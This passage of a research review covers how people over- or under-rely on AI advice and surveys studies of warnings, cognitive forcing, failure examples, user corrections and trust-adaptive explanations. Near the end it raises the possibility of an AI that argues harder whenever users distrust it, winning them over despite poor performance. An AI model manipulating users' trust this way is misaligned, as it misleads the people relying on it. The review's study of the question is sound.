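The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. The reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted for whether the model was right, but not when they included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The rates for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format. The formats had broadly similar effects on radiologists with more and less experience, and on generalists and specialists.

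In a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse when a model gave a biased response. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards didn't help. They tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, so some of them probably had doubts but couldn't find a better answer.

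### Professionals at work

There is less evidence about other professions. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, human resources and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. It is unclear from court records why judges depart from risk scores. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which the usual preference for algorithmic advice was weaker among people with a lot of expertise in the subject.

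Security analysts might respond similarly, but the evidence comes from students. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students reports on software weaknesses from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Students disagreed with a recommendation more often when they thought it came from an AI, although they didn't consider the AI more biased than a human expert. Those who knew more about security disagreed with recommendations less often, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference.

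In medicine, trials with real patients are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Readers who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, with 44% less screen-reading work. Readers may still have overlooked some of the cancers that the AI missed, but it helped them find more cancers overall.

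Using AI could still weaken professionals' own skills. Sánchez also reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for growths that might become cancer. In procedures done without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may also have differed between the two periods. But the result resembles those of laboratory experiments in which people kept making an AI's errors after they no longer had its help.

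Clinicians also can't tell how good a model is from their medical expertise alone. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and had no alert to judge in the cases the model missed.

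## Which other measures bring reliance into line with a system's quality?

Neither professional training nor explanations reliably stop people from following a model's mistakes. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how people approach the advice, such as by warning them about errors or making them think before they see the advice. These measures may help people tell right advice from wrong, or they may just make people reject more of both.

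The final score depends on whether a measure reduces acceptance of all advice or only of wrong advice. The imaginary participant who decided 100 cases switched to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in 6 of the 10 where only she was right. She got 78 cases right overall. Suppose a warning makes her 20 percentage points less likely to switch, whether the advice is right or wrong. She then follows right advice in 10 cases and wrong advice in 4. Her overreliance falls from 60% to 40%, but her underreliance rises from 30% to 50%, and her score drops to 76. If the warning had reduced only her acceptance of wrong advice, she would have scored 80.

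General scepticism lowers her score because the AI is right in most of their disagreements. If the AI were wrong in most of them, the same scepticism would raise her score. Experiments that show people unusually many wrong answers can therefore make scepticism look like better judgment.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared how three changes to a language model's advice affected overreliance and underreliance. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced both. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, or leaving people to infer the answer, helped them resist wrong advice. But both changes also seemed to make people reject correct advice more often, although this could be due to chance. On a second task, none of the three changes detectably improved appropriate reliance, so the disclaimer may not help with other kinds of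 question.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it with AI advice. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

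The 199 online workers saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
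| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The paper doesn't report underreliance separately, but judging by its averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to about 67% with cognitive forcing. Scepticism therefore increased more for wrong suggestions than for right ones, but right suggestions were three times as common, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the gain.

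The three forcing designs, one of which was the usual laboratory procedure of answering before seeing the advice, did not differ detectably.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more did tend to do worse when it was wrong.

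The researchers also conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy mental effort. In that half of the sample, the rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But on the meals the AI got wrong, the two halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. The gap was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. Those who enjoyed mental effort trusted the AI less under forcing, while the others trusted it just as much.

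A later experiment applied the idea to writing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's draft and its plan, a list of the steps it proposed to take. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. Yet people found the what-if question more helpful, so designers who rely on users' opinions could choose the less effective question.

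This study differed from the meal experiment in both the task and the forcing, so it wasn't a replication. It is also weak evidence that people became better at telling good drafts from bad ones, because its research questions covered overreliance but not underreliance.

### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a brief warning could stop people from copying a biased AI and from repeating its errors later. They used the same fictitious diagnosis task as in their earlier work on inherited bias. The AI always mislabelled one kind of cell sample, so it was wrong on 10 of 60 samples.

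In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment had 198 participants online, and the third had 243. In both, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

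| Experiment | Group | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment suggests that stating the error rate helps. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read no figure, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy, though they found no significant difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups.

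The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no detectable difference while people had the AI. Once they worked alone, people who had used the AI without a warning made more errors than people who had never used it. People who had been warned did not make detectably more errors than those who had never used it. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people after the AI's help had ended, but this evidence is indirect because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

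The warnings didn't noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI would have got nearly everything right. The experiments therefore can't show whether warned people judged the advice better or just paid less attention to it. On a harder task, people who ignored the AI would also lose the benefit of its correct answers.

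Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong didn't seem to be enough to stop people from copying its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had read no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, which was closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still copied its mistakes most often.

Warnings can also be wrong. In the investment experiment by Gaba and colleagues, a false warning about bias made people avoid a fair model. Vicente and Matute cite this result and advise developers to match warnings to a model's actual performance.

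### Showing where a model fails

Unlike a general warning, examples of a model's failures might help people identify which answers to doubt, if they can recognise similar cases later. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who had no special training. Each person rated a real model's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Each prediction came with a score for how familiar the image was to the model and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

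The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One group saw no example predictions, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group saw both and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

People who learned about this weakness trusted the individual predictions about 6 points out of 100 more than people who saw no examples, and also thought the predictions were more accurate. Perhaps the openness reassured them. But their trust was not detectably different from that of people who saw the same examples without the weakness, so the extra information in general may have mattered more than the disclosure.

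Learning about the model's weakness had an inconsistent effect on calibration. The researchers compared people's ratings with several measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases those people had seen. Knowing about the weakness made a detectable difference to the gap between rating and performance in only about half of these comparisons.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. This is partly due to how they measured calibration. If the model makes more mistakes in one person's 15 cases than in another's, the same trust rating will be a different distance from the model's accuracy for each person. In the trust ratings alone, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and adding the introduction explained another 5.4%, so the two were about equally important.

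Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never learned which predictions were right. The experiment also didn't ask them to act on the predictions, so it can't show whether disclosing a weakness reduces overreliance or underreliance.

### Letting users correct the system

Correcting a model's mistakes might also teach people where it fails, but it could make those mistakes more memorable and lower trust too far. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this in three experiments.

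In the first study, 107 people checked 90 images in which a simulated system had looked for human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Half of the groups believed the system was learning from their feedback, but its accuracy stayed at 80%.

According to the paper's abstract, correcting errors lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment. People who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time, though this is weaker evidence for the abstract's claim. That claim fits the team's earlier study better, and the new experiment reuses some of that study's data. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

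The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the system's answers, and others also changed its list of the most relevant words. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a system makes people think less of it when there is one right answer, such as where a face is, but not when they are giving an opinion, such as which words matter most. They may be right, but the tasks differed in many other ways. People thought the face detector became less accurate over time and the text classifier more accurate, though neither changed. Even people who gave no feedback thought the text classifier had improved, so the kind of feedback can't fully explain the difference.

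None of the three experiments measured whether people followed the system's advice, but Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they had some control over it. Letting users make corrections might therefore reduce underreliance, though corrections take extra time and mental effort. It could also lead people to use a system they should abandon.

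### Adapting the advice to the user's trust

Most of these measures treat every user the same, although some people need more scepticism and others less. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had an AI change its behaviour according to how much each person trusted it at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed imaginary patients. For each of 30 problems, people answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

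Before testing any changes, the researchers confirmed that doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In one experiment, 60 laypeople answered science questions with help from a real language model. For half of them, the model adapted to their trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

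| | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results suggest that people judged the advice better, rather than just becoming more or less sceptical. In the experiments with a simulated AI, giving reasons against its answer when trust was high reduced overreliance in every setting. In at least one setting, people must also have rejected correct advice less often, because overreliance and underreliance together fell by more than overreliance alone. This may be because people could see that the arguments against correct answers were weak. Always giving reasons for the AI's answer worked less well and made doctors' final diagnoses less accurate.

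Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because they had to wait 15 seconds before answering when the AI gave supporting reasons. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, without any explanation. A message saying "AI is thinking" before the advice did not help people whose trust was low.

The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. The comparisons at low and high trust aren't fully randomised, because the AI's behaviour could affect who later reported low or high trust.

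In ordinary use, either people would have to keep reporting their trust, which would be tiresome, or the system would have to infer it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and the best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings.

Low trust is sometimes justified. In one setting, the simulated AI was overconfident and right 64% of the time, while people working alone were right 67% of the time. An AI that argues harder whenever people distrust it could win them over even if it performs poorly. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the technique to manipulate people.

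### Do these measures work against demographic bias?

The AIs in these experiments made mistakes about things such as carbohydrates, cell colours and science questions, not about groups of people. The hiring and loan experiments described earlier come closer to testing measures against demographic bias.

In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, despite a warning. Everyone with the discriminatory AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced their reliance. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the main effect of telling people about a model's bias was to undo the harm from charts explaining its predictions.

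Cognitive forcing may help less with this kind of bias than with obvious mistakes. A loan officer who has to pause before accepting a refusal may notice an error in the applicant's file, but she still can't see whether the model refuses women too often. A warning about bias could lead her to approve more women, which might narrow the gap in approval rates. But she would need to know which refusals the bias had caused to correct those without overturning sound ones.
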